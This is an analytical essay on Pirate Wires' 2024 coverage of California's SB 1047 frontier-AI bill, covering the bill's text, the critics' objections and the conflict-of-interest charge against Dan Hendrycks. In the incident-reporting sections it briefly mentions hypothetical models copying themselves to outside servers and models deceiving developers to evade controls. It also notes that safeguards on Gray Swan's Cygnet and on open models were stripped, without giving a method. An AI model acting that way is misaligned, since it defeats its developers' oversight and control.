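# Pirate Wires, Mike Solana and the fight against California's SB 1047

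## The newsletter, its editor and the bill

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers of these models to take precautions against disasters on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. It would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so people far outside the state took sides.

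Pirate Wires, a newsletter on technology, politics and culture that Mike Solana founded and edits, opposed SB 1047. It ran five pieces on the bill between the end of May and the end of August 2024. In them, its writers argued that the bill was unworkable, that Dan Hendrycks, one of its leading advocates, had a conflict of interest, and that effective altruists had steered Wiener. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and part of it prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI.

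### Pirate Wires and Mike Solana

Solana started a podcast in March 2020 and the newsletter that summer, at first on the publishing platform Substack. The newsletter was a side project to his job at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Suderman (2022) reported in *Mike Solana Wants You to Commit Thought-Crimes* that he was a vice president in charge of the firm's branding. He was still at Founders Fund when he appeared on a podcast for Newcomer's *Silicon Valley's Media War* (2025), where the hosts introduced him as both the firm's chief marketing officer and editor-in-chief of Pirate Wires. He therefore held both posts throughout the fight over SB 1047.

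The newsletter grew into a small media company with several titles. One covers San Francisco politics, another covers optimistic science, and a third, The Industry, covers the technology business and published two of the pieces on SB 1047. Most of the content is behind a paywall, at $20 a month or $120 a year, and Solana promises on the site's welcome page that the paywall will stay. The company is usually said to have more than 100,000 subscribers, but it is unclear how many pay. If all of them did, even at the annual price, it would take in about $12 million a year. That would be a lot for an outlet whose founder was asking wealthy readers in the summer of 2024 to buy 20 gift subscriptions each.

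The kind of people who read Pirate Wires matters more here than their number. Christopher Beam, who profiled Solana for The Atlantic in October 2024, called the newsletter a "must-read among Silicon Valley's anti-woke crowd". The profile's opening, which RealClearBooks reprinted as *The Most Opinionated Man in America* (2024), lists Solana's views: building things is good, the press is too hard on technology companies, talk of "misinformation" is an excuse to stifle speech, and the moon should be a state. Zoë Bernard, writing in Business Insider that July, treated Pirate Wires as part of a new pro-technology press that wealthy founders and investors had come to prefer to the old one. In the passage that Longreads picked out in *Inside the Broletariat Revolution* (2024), Bernard listed the newsletter's usual targets, among them Anthony Fauci, diversity programmes at Google and the head of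 NPR, and judged that Solana was angriest at San Francisco's liberal politicians, who include Wiener. Other journalists have called the outlet "libertarian" or "conservative", and it has a following on the tech right, a loose label for founders, investors and writers with right-wing or libertarian views who oppose much regulation of their industry.

Solana explained his approach in a long letter to subscribers, *We Are the Media Now* (Solana, 2024), around 4 July 2024, two weeks before the first of the summer's articles on the bill. He argues that a news company needs subscriptions, advertising and its own means of reaching readers, and that the web start-ups of the 2010s failed because they borrowed their audience from Facebook. He also argues that promising to welcome every point of view is a poor way to build a publication, because nobody pays for one that stands for nothing in particular.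 He thinks readers can handle a slant if they know about it: "the more we share our biases, the more our readers trust us".

Solana is open about his bias. He wrote that the technology industry needs a counterweight to a hostile press, and he asked people in the industry to bring their scoops to a "value-aligned" outlet and stop feeding reporters who hate them. He also denied being a cheerleader, with some justification, since he could point to harsh coverage of Apple and of Google's Gemini image generator. But his formula for covering a technology company was to ask first what it is working on and whether the work is any good, and then, if it is, "who is trying to destroy it, and why?" The coverage of SB 1047 more or less followed that path, moving from the contents of the bill to the people behind it.

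Founders Fund and Thiel are known to have backed Pirate Wires. Solana wrote that he had raised a round of financing 18 months earlier, which puts it around January 2023, but he did not disclose the amount or the investors. Beam raised the question of whether Silicon Valley's money shapes the coverage, and Solana insisted that Pirate Wires is fully independent. He may well be right that no investor tells him what to print, and no one has produced evidence that Founders Fund had a hand in the articles on SB 1047. His financial independence is more doubtful, because he drew a salary from a venture capital firm while venture capitalists were among the bill's loudest opponents. Readers of the articles ought to know that, just as they ought to know who funded the bill's supporters.

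### What SB 1047 would have done

Senator Scott Wiener first floated the idea in September 2023 with a placeholder bill that did little more than state an intention. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office promised clear safety standards for developers of the most powerful systems and no new duties for start-ups with weaker ones. The text then changed several times. The July 2024 version matters most for the Pirate Wires articles, and Sanjana Friedman described it in some detail in the newsletter in *California's Controversial AI Bill*.

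The bill applied only to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Friedman put the biggest training run to date, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, so on her figures no existing model qualified. But the computing power used to train the leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and she expected several models to exceed the threshold within a year or so.

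Fine-tuning complicated this. It means training a model further, usually on narrower data and at a small fraction of the original cost, and anyone can do it to a model whose developer has released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Under the July text, someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations had made a new covered model. Anything short of that was a "derivative" of the old one, and the original developer had to consider its risks too, even when someone else had done the tuning. By August the bill also had a cost test, which the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024), a summary from an advocacy group, gives as more than $10 million spent on the fine-tuning.

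What developers had to prevent was "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and harm on the same scale from a model acting on its own, with a further category for harms of similar gravity. A developer's duties began before training did:

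- Write a safety and security protocol, and protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers.
- Build in the means to shut down the model completely, in training or in use, along with any copies the developer still controlled.
- Identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
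- Reassess the model every year, report to the state on compliance under penalty of perjury and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor.
- Report any safety incident within 72 hours. Theft or accidental release of the weights counted as an incident, and so did a model's acting in ways no user had asked for.

Those reports would have gone to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under a board of five appointees. The division could publish anonymised accounts of incidents, advise the governor on whether to declare an AI emergency and, from 2027, adjust the thresholds that decided which models the bill covered. The power to sue lay with the state's Attorney General, to whom the division could pass on suspected violations. The bill also provided for whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups.

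Three organisations co-sponsored the bill, which in California means that they formally backed it and helped its author develop it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis lists them as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The first is the lobbying body of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks leads and that works on catastrophic risks from AI. CAIS had taken large grants from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the biggest funder of EA-linked work, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz. Encode Justice is a youth organisation that wants guardrails on AI. Economic Security California Action belongs to a network that campaigns against corporate power and for a guaranteed income, concerns quite different from those of CAIS. Pirate Wires covered the CAIS Action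 Fund at length but published very little about the other two co-sponsors.

### Versions and votes

Wiener described SB 1047 to Fortune (2024) as a "light touch, basic safety bill", but the magazine also reported complaints from opponents that its language was too vague to comply with. Analysts for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee agreed with Wiener about the burden, calling it "not onerous", but acknowledged that several parts of the bill needed more work and recorded his promises to revise them.

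The largest revision came in mid-August. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases. The state's Government Operations Agency took over issuing guidance, under a board of nine members instead of five. The revision also burdened developers by moving the start of outside audits up two years, to 2026. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credited many of the amendments to the AI company Anthropic, which had offered to support the bill if it was changed.

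| Date (2024) | Stage | Vote or main change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| June and July | Text under amendment in the Assembly | Threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million; Frontier Model Division; annual reports under penalty of perjury |
| 15 August | Wiener accepts major amendments | No Frontier Model Division, no perjury penalty; "reasonable care" |
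| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate approves the amended text | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | He objects mainly that it singles out models by size |

Press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office give different counts for the last two votes. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* reports 49–15 for the first, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* reports 29–9 for the second. His staff issued each release on the day of the vote, so late additions or changes to the roll probably explain the differences, which don't affect either result.

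The dates of the Pirate Wires articles matter because an objection that is fair to one version of the bill may not apply to the next. Solana wrote about the bill as it left the Senate. Friedman and her colleague Brandon Gorrell wrote about the July text, which still included the Frontier Model Division.

### The articles

These are the five pieces, in order:

- **31 May, Mike Solana.** In Pirate Wires' *Bug Man vs the Robots* (2024), Solana claimed that the bill would "effectively ban" open-source AI development in California, and called Wiener a "bugman".
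- **17 July, Sanjana Friedman.** Her cheat sheet explained the bill's provisions and backers, and criticised it as vague, onerous and likely to have effects far beyond California.
- **19 July, Brandon Gorrell.** Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company that might profit from the bill.
- **August, no author given in the audio edition.** Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to CA's AI Bill as it Nears Vote* covered the academics and politicians who had joined Silicon Valley in opposing it.
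- **August, Dean W. Ball.** Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, attributed Wiener's persistence to his long relationship with effective altruists and to the California legislature's ambition to regulate technology for the whole country.

The main Pirate Wires (2024) site dates Gorrell's report 19 July. One copy is dated 19 June, which must be a mistake, because Gorrell mentions testimony that Hendrycks gave on 2 July. Ball's essay is undated, but he wrote it after Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill and before the Assembly voted on 28 August.

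Whether five pieces in three months make a campaign depends on how one defines the word. There is no sign that anyone planned them in advance, and the first would have been an odd way to start. In it, Solana was more divided about the bill than any of the later writers. He insulted Wiener and the governor, and wondered whether someone was "pulling the strings from the shadows". But he also asked whether the bill was really unacceptable. He wrote that if engineers truly are building something more decisive in war than nuclear weapons, perhaps nobody should hand it to hostile governments as open source, and he mocked the venture capitalists who treated the question as off limits.

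The later pieces do rely on one another. Friedman referred readers to Solana's article for the story so far, Gorrell referred them to Friedman's for background on the bill, and Ball referred them to Gorrell's for the facts about Hendrycks. Gorrell also wrote that the CAIS Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name", a phrase that appears twice in Ball's essay. The articles and posts were a campaign in the ordinary newspaper sense, since they ran under one editor, opposed the bill, and grew more personal as the vote approached. Solana is responsible for the decision to publish them, but the writers are responsible for their own claims, and those about the bill's text are chiefly Friedman's and Ball's.

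## The objections to the bill's text

Friedman published her cheat sheet on 17 July, so it describes the 3 July version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). She thought the bill was unlikely to change much more. Within a month Wiener had accepted the largest amendments of the summer. According to FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker, they were added to the text on 19 August, and another round followed on 22 August. Ball's essay dates from the second half of August and could be based on either version. He held that the many revisions had not changed the bill's basic structure, so it is fair to test his claims against the version both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

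### Whom the bill would have covered

On Friedman's figures, the bill would have started to apply very soon. The largest training run she knew of had used half the threshold's computing power. Doubling that would take six months if computing power grew fourfold a year, or about five months if it grew fivefold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing in June, put the leading models at roughly a tenth of the threshold. At the same growth rates, they would reach it in 17 to 20 months, around the start of 2026, when the bill's fines would have begun. Encode Justice correctly told the committee that no model of this size publicly existed yet, but that would not have stayed true for long.

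The bill would have covered few developers, though, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million in computing power. The two conditions together imply a price of a dollar per 10^18 operations. If that price halved, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, and a developer would need twice the computing power to be covered. Cheaper computing therefore could not bring small companies under the bill. Orrick's *California Looks to Regulate Cutting-Edge Frontier AI Models* (2024) likewise treats the bill as concerning the most powerful and well-funded models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, calls the claim that the bill directly covered start-ups and academics perhaps the most widespread error. Friedman avoided that error and gave both conditions correctly, although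 she opened by telling "devs" to prepare themselves when most of them had no need to.

The critics had a stronger case on fine-tuning than Brookings acknowledged. Its commentary faults Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, for claiming that the bill applied to fine-tuning whatever the cost. But the July text set the threshold for fine-tuned models at 3 × 10^25 operations of computing power, with no minimum cost. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, so small start-ups were not at risk at first. But computing gets cheaper, and from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the threshold. The August amendments added a minimum cost of $10 million.

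### Vagueness and perjury

Friedman objected mainly that researchers would have to swear that their models posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm, even though experts do not agree on what the risks are. She took the point partly from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford.

The July text required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify each year that the developer had complied with its duties, including the duty not to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Friedman's paraphrase therefore has a basis, since swearing to compliance meant swearing, among other things, that no such risk existed. But the same certificate had to describe the harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the developer's precautions would be insufficient, which is hard to reconcile with swearing that the model was safe beyond doubt.

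Perjury in California also requires a person to willfully state that something is true while knowing that it is false, as Brookings explains. Disagreement among experts therefore protects the signer, because an officer who sincerely sides with one camp has not lied if the other turns out to be right. Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, had told founders that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". That was false, and Wiener's open letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), replies that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." According to a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with anjney midha*, misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency could mean jail. That is closer to the law, provided the misrepresentation is deliberate. Friedman made neither claim. She asked how anyone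 could sign, and an officer could do so because the perjury clause required only honesty.

Her charge of vagueness is the stronger one. Before training began, a developer had to name tests and results "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The July text's only explanation of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. That answers the critics who complained of having to "prove" or "guarantee" safety, but it leaves unclear how far short of certainty is good enough. It is hard to see how anyone could name sufficient tests for a model that did not exist yet, let alone for derivatives that others might later make from it. Brookings concedes that it is difficult to bring out everything a frontier model can do and that the industry's methods are still developing.

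A developer who made an honest wrong guess could also face a large fine. The July text let the Attorney General seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones, even if no harm had followed. For a model just over the threshold, the first fine could reach $10 million. Wiener wrongly told the investors that his bill let the state sue only if a catastrophe occurred.

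The August amendments dealt with most of this. With the perjury penalty gone, lying in the annual statement became a civil matter. The new standard, "reasonable care", means roughly the care that a sensible developer would take in the same circumstances. To guide the courts, the final bill listed four considerations:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
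- how it compared with the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

The duty to name sufficient tests became a duty to take reasonable care in testing, which a developer can meet even when the science is unsettled. Brookings judged that the change probably meant less rigour on safety and more legal certainty.

Fines on developers now depended on death, injury, damage to property, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be "critical", and the clause on injunctions contained no condition about harm, so Brookings goes too far in reading the change as barring any suit until critical harm has happened or is imminent. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the new text was clearer and more flexible but still found "substantial problems" with it. Eleveld and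 Jaisimha (2024), in contrast, complained in *California SB 1047* that the technology lobby had turned a watchdog into a lapdog.

### Unelected officials

Friedman agreed with the Context Fund, an AI policy group, that the bill would give unelected officials without term limits "unilateral power" over AI safety standards. Nearly all regulators are unelected, so the objection depends on what these officials could do.

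The Frontier Model Division would have had less power than this objection suggests. It would have issued standards, but developers would only have had to "consider" them. It would have advised the Attorney General on violations, but he would have decided whether to sue, and a court would have decided the case. The state's Judicial Council could have ignored the division's draft jury instructions. The division's guidance on AI emergencies could not have limited the governor's authority "in any way".

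The Division's real power was over the computing thresholds, which it would have reset every year from 2027. Analysts for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this discretion tightly constrained, because the Division had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards and could not change the $100 million condition. They were right about newly trained models, but the Division had more discretion over fine-tuning than they suggested, because no dollar minimum applied there. The Context Fund was wrong about enforcement and exaggerated the Division's power over standards.

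The August amendments removed the Division, along with its fees, emergency advice and jury instructions. The enlarged board gained experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The final bill barred board members from holding a financial interest in the companies they regulated and limited them to eight consecutive years, which answers the complaint about term limits. The state's power over audits grew, however. The Division would only have advised on good practice, whereas the Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval, would have issued binding rules. Ball could still fairly object that appointed officials would write safety "guidelines", but except on audits, developers would only have had to consider them.

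### Reach beyond California

Friedman and Wiener agreed that the bill reached beyond California but disagreed about whether that was good. She quoted his statement that a laboratory could not escape the bill by leaving the state, because it applied to any developer doing business there. The phrase "doing business" appears in neither the July text nor the final one. Both define a developer as a person who trains a covered model, without mentioning location. The "doing business" rule is Wiener's own explanation, by analogy with California's privacy law, and the courts would have had to decide how far the state's authority extended.

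He was answering Y Combinator, which had made the opposite complaint, that companies outside California would be free of the burden and innovation would therefore move away. The two objections conflict, because a developer gains nothing by moving to Texas if the law applies to it in every state. A developer might still avoid the law by withholding a model from California. The House Science Committee Democrats warned of this in another August letter, citing Meta's decision not to release advanced multimodal systems in Europe.

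Ball developed the argument most fully, calling it the "Sacramento Effect" after the "Brussels Effect", by which European rules shape products sold elsewhere. Frontier AI costs a great deal to build and very little to distribute, so a developer makes one product for every market. The first regulator whose market is too large to abandon can then set terms for all the others. SB 1047 fits this argument well, since its duties began before training and a developer could hardly train a model safely for California alone. Ball also quoted a European official, Gerard de Graaf, as saying that SB 1047 and two other Californian bills together covered 70 to 80 per cent of what the EU's AI Act covers. The figure is weak evidence about SB 1047, because the other two bills concerned algorithmic bias and deepfakes.

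The objection to the bill's national reach was therefore sound as a description of its likely effect, and the August amendments did not address it. The final text yielded to federal law where federal law pre-empted it, as any state law must. Whether national reach is a fault depends on what one thinks a state should do when Congress does not act. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reports that Wiener agreed a federal solution was needed and defended state rules for as long as Congress did nothing. Friedman called the bill an "extrajudicial compliance mechanism", which is mistaken because the state would have had to enforce it in court.

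### Open models

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot recall them or control what people do with them. Critics therefore feared the bill's requirement that developers build in a "full shutdown", and Pirate Wires' August piece on the groundswell of opposition lists this "kill switch" among their complaints. Wiener said an amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told the open-source community to "rest easy". The July text was less clear, because it covered derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer" but also listed "a covered model" with no such limit. Brookings, which is hard on the bill's opponents elsewhere, calls the text ambiguous on this point. The August version applied the limit to covered models too, which removed the basis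 for the objection. SB 53, the narrower law on frontier AI that Wiener carried in 2025, dropped the duty. The Assembly committee notes that developers need only disclose whether they can shut down a model under their control.

Ball's argument about open models, which did not rely on the shutdown clause, is the most serious one that Pirate Wires published on the text. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, which attacked Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, named him as a good-faith critic. Ball predicted the "gradual death" of open-source AI at the frontier for two reasons. He argued that developers would be liable for major crimes that other people committed with their models, which would make each open release riskier. He also thought the state's guidelines would probably include demands that open developers cannot meet, as he believed the federal AI Safety Institute's recent guidelines on misuse already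 did. In June, the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) had similarly predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out".

On liability, Ball was right that the bill counted harm done by third parties, but he left out that a crime committed with a model would not have made its developer liable unless the developer had breached a duty. Wiener replied that anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, while his bill let only the Attorney General sue over its safety duties. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed that the bill's main addition to existing law was transparency. This narrows Ball's point but doesn't refute it, because he claimed only a marginal increase in risk, and a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, enforced by the Attorney General, would still add some legal risk to an open release.

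How much it would add depends on how easily people can tamper with a model's safeguards. Brookings reports that a determined person can strip them from a current open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that releases a model's weights therefore cannot count on its safeguards, and a jury might find that releasing the weights of a dangerous model was not reasonable care.

Analysts at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also questioned how the bill treated models modified by others. The original developer would remain responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power that the bill's threshold set for initial training. But OpenAI had reported that 50 to 100 examples, which the analysts put at about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. GPT-4 was trained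 on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures. The analysts wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning.

The August text narrowed this responsibility, perhaps by accident. It limited it to harms that the developer's own creation or release of the model had caused or "materially enabled". It also added the $10 million figure to the definition of a derivative. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than that was no longer a derivative, and several of the bill's duties would not have covered the cheap tampering that most worried its supporters. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since developers still had to assess the risks of later modification, and a court might well have read the clause differently.

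Ball's point about guidelines was stronger. *Setting the Record Straight*, the supporters' reply to House Democrats, denies that the bill made federal testing guidance compulsory, and the bill's wording supports that denial. But the final bill required California's own guidance to be consistent, at a minimum, with that of the federal AI Safety Institute, whose recommendations Ball thought impossible for open developers to follow. A developer that ignored such guidance would have had to justify doing so in a case about reasonable care. Ball therefore had good grounds for saying that the bill would discourage open releases at the frontier. His forecast of "death" depended on how juries and officials would behave, and it was never tested because the bill was vetoed.

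### Incident reports

The cheat sheet is wrong about safety incidents. Friedman wrote that developers might have to report a model for acting without a user's request "regardless of whether this behavior is deleterious or not". She quoted the item on autonomous behaviour accurately but omitted the July text's condition for every item on the list, that an incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". An AI agent that tidied a folder without being asked would not have counted as an incident, but one that copied itself to an outside server might have.

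Her reading is partly right, because the behaviour did not have to do any damage. A developer would have had 72 hours to decide whether something harmless so far had raised the risk of a disaster, and engineers could easily disagree about that. The August amendments kept the definition, extended it to derivatives and sent the reports to the Attorney General. SB 53 later moved part of the way towards Friedman's position. It limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts when it leads to death or injury. But according to the National Law Review, a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls still counts if that materially increases catastrophic risk, even before anyone is hurt.

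## The conflict-of-interest charge against Dan Hendrycks

On 19 July, two days after publishing Friedman's cheat sheet on the bill's text, Pirate Wires ran an article in which Gorrell argued that Hendrycks could profit from a bill that his own organisation, CAIS, had helped to write.

A person has a conflict of interest when a private stake could influence a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict in any case about that company, even if she rules against it. The appearance of a conflict is weaker, because outsiders have reason to suspect such a stake but it may turn out to be trivial or irrelevant to the judgement. Self-dealing is much worse than either, because it means someone has used a position to enrich himself. Proving it takes evidence of what he did, such as a clause he asked for because it would sell his product.

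Gorrell's headline, "The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill," presented the conflict as a fact. In the article, he hinted at self-dealing but did not allege it, writing only that there "could be" a significant conflict.

### Gorrell's case

Gorrell's argument in Pirate Wires has four premises:

1. The CAIS Action Fund wrote the bill "in all but name", and Hendrycks took a close part in the work.
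2. The bill required developers to test their largest models and, later, to hire outside auditors.
3. Gray Swan, an AI security company, had products that could supply what developers would need.
4. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan and stood to gain if it did well.

He concluded that Hendrycks could make money from a market he had helped create. He also thought Hendrycks could gain "outsized power" over the industry by setting the standards for a safe model and controlling the means of enforcing them.

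Gray Swan had been working out of public view until it launched on Tuesday 16 July. Gorrell assembled the case that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, but the suspicion did not start with Pirate Wires. Gorrell quotes answers that Hendrycks posted on Wednesday, when people were already suggesting he had a conflict.

### Who wrote the bill

Most of what Gorrell knew about the drafting came from Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, who had discussed it in May on Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. Calvin said CAIS had set up the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help, and a charity is not suited to direct policy work. Wiener had already published his placeholder bill when he asked the co-sponsors to help him develop it. They gave technical advice, Calvin said, but Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. Gorrell's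 tidied quotation of this passage omits a garbled phrase in the podcast's transcript about "amendment to language," although it would have helped his case.

Calvin had an obvious reason to play down his employer's role, but "in all but name" still claims more than Gorrell could show. His evidence about Hendrycks personally was a detailed thread defending the bill soon after its introduction, a link to a campaign page that the Action Fund had paid for, and testimony to a legislative committee on 2 July. These show that Hendrycks knew the bill well and campaigned for it, but not that he drafted any particular clause. The summary above Gorrell's article makes the more modest claim that the fund "helped draft the bill". *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) also credited Hendrycks with "a big role in drafting" it.

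The modest claim is enough for Gorrell's argument. Hendrycks could have a conflict of interest without having the final say, because legislators relied on his technical judgement and testimony. Calvin's point about who made the decisions is a good answer to the charge that CAIS controlled the bill, but it doesn't address Hendrycks's stake.

After hearing from Calvin, Pirate Wires made one of the article's two corrections, changing the order of events to say that Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor the bill. The editor's note conflicts with this revised text, because it quotes Calvin as saying the fund was created after the request to co-sponsor. In both versions Wiener approached CAIS first, which counts against the suspicion that CAIS came up with the bill to create customers for Gray Swan.

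### Audits and the tools behind them

Hendrycks's main defence was that Gray Swan would not profit from the kind of audit the bill required. He compared these audits to the work of the accounting firm PwC, saying they would check whether a developer had done what it promised rather than whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer the bill's audits, and that he was not involved in any such effort as an "advisor".

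The bill's July text mostly supports Hendrycks. It required developers to write their safety protocols clearly enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. The auditor had to report on the steps the developer had taken, any breaches and the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor had to sign the report. An accounting firm could do much of that. But the audit covered compliance with the whole section, which also required "reasonable" safeguards and tests "sufficient" to give reasonable assurance. An auditor probably could not sign off on those duties without forming some view of whether the testing was good enough, so the distinction Hendrycks drew was less clear than he made it sound.

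The article's other correction also concerns the audits. Gorrell had originally written that the Frontier Model Division could designate the auditors, which was about two weeks out of date. According to the California Legislature's committee analysis of 18 June, the Division would accredit auditors, and a developer would need a certificate from one of them. The amendments of 3 July removed these provisions and let developers choose any auditor who followed the profession's best practices.

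The correction at the foot of the page weakens the argument considerably. A state office that picks the auditors can give business to a favoured company, and a person with influence over the office could try to sway its choice. Without accreditation, there was little basis for the idea that Hendrycks might control how the state enforced its standards, since enforcement was up to the Attorney General and the courts.

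The same committee analysis lists the requirement for outside audits starting in 2028 among the committee's own proposed amendments. The Action Fund may well have wanted it, but an allegation of self-dealing would have needed evidence that Hendrycks had asked for it, or for another clause that would have favoured Gray Swan, and Gorrell offered none.

Gorrell's argument about the tools was stronger than his argument about the audits. He called Hendrycks's replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst", because a firm like PwC would need data from somewhere, and a product like Gray Swan's Shade could collect it. Shade automatically attacks a model to find its weaknesses, and a developer's protocol might well have named that sort of test. Hendrycks had denied that Gray Swan would carry out the audits, but the company could still sell tools for them. Gorrell also showed that Hendrycks had understated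 his role at Gray Swan, whose website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

Cygnet, the company's other product, fits the argument less well. It was a small language model, far below the bill's threshold, that Gray Swan had hardened against misuse. A developer with a $100 million model had little use for it, except perhaps as a demonstration of methods the developer could license. Someone got past Cygnet's safeguards within days of the launch, and Dean Ball asked on X whether Hendrycks and his colleagues could have "reasonably foreseen" this, as the bill would demand of others. The criticism was fair, and the breach also makes it harder to believe that Gray Swan was about to set the safety standard for the whole industry.

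### How much money was at stake

The bill would have created few customers for Gray Swan. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a blog post that ended up supporting the bill, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as the Californian companies it would affect. A generous estimate is that ten developers would each train one covered model a year for $100 million in computing power and spend 1 per cent of that on outside testing tools. The market would then be worth $10 million a year, which Gray Swan would have to share with competitors. The number of developers and the 1 per cent share are guesses, and larger training runs would raise the total.

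The bill would not have created all of that spending either. The committee's analysts thought the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Large developers could also have done much of the testing themselves, because the July text required outside auditors but not outside testers.

The audits were more than three years away, but the July text set no such delay for testing. A developer had to identify its tests before it trained a covered model, so demand for a tool like Shade could have come well before demand for auditors. This weakens any defense that supporters could base on the audit delay.

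Ten million dollars a year is a small sum in AI, but a large one for a start-up that had launched that week. The one contract Gorrell reported, with the UK government, was worth about £129,000. He took it as a sign that Gray Swan was close to regulators and might sponsor similar legislation in Britain. A simpler reading is that the company could find a paying customer without a law like SB 1047.

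By the definition above, Hendrycks had a conflict of interest on 19 July. He was advising on and campaigning for a bill that could have raised the value of a company he partly owned. Any gain would probably have been modest, and it would have come more from testing tools than from audits, but a conflict of interest doesn't require a large or certain gain.

Gorrell did not say whether Hendrycks had told Wiener, or the committee he testified to on 2 July, about his stake in Gray Swan. The company had not yet launched, so legislators could not easily have found out for themselves. Knowing about the stake would have let them discount his advice accordingly, so if Hendrycks did not tell them, the complaint against him is stronger than the one Gorrell made.

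### The divestment

On 25 July, six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) stated that it took no position on SB 1047, that it was not and would not become "an AI compliance auditing company", and that its business did not depend on the bill. It said Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Hendrycks announced the same on X, as Goldman reports. He also challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their own stakes.

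Gray Swan promised not to design its products to meet the bill's "auditing requirements". Like Hendrycks's earlier reply, this did not address Gorrell's better argument, which was about testing. The divestment dealt with that argument anyway, because Hendrycks's finances no longer depended on what Gray Swan sold or to whom.

Solana responded to the news by posting on X that AI safety advocates were "admitting their conflict of interest". The charge has some merit, because giving up the shares suggests that Hendrycks thought a reasonable person could see a conflict. But Gray Swan admitted only to the appearance of one, and people often sell shares to remove a doubt they consider unfounded. It was also unfair of Solana to accuse advocates in general, because the stake belonged to Hendrycks alone, and Gorrell had reported nothing similar about Calvin or the bill's other two co-sponsors.

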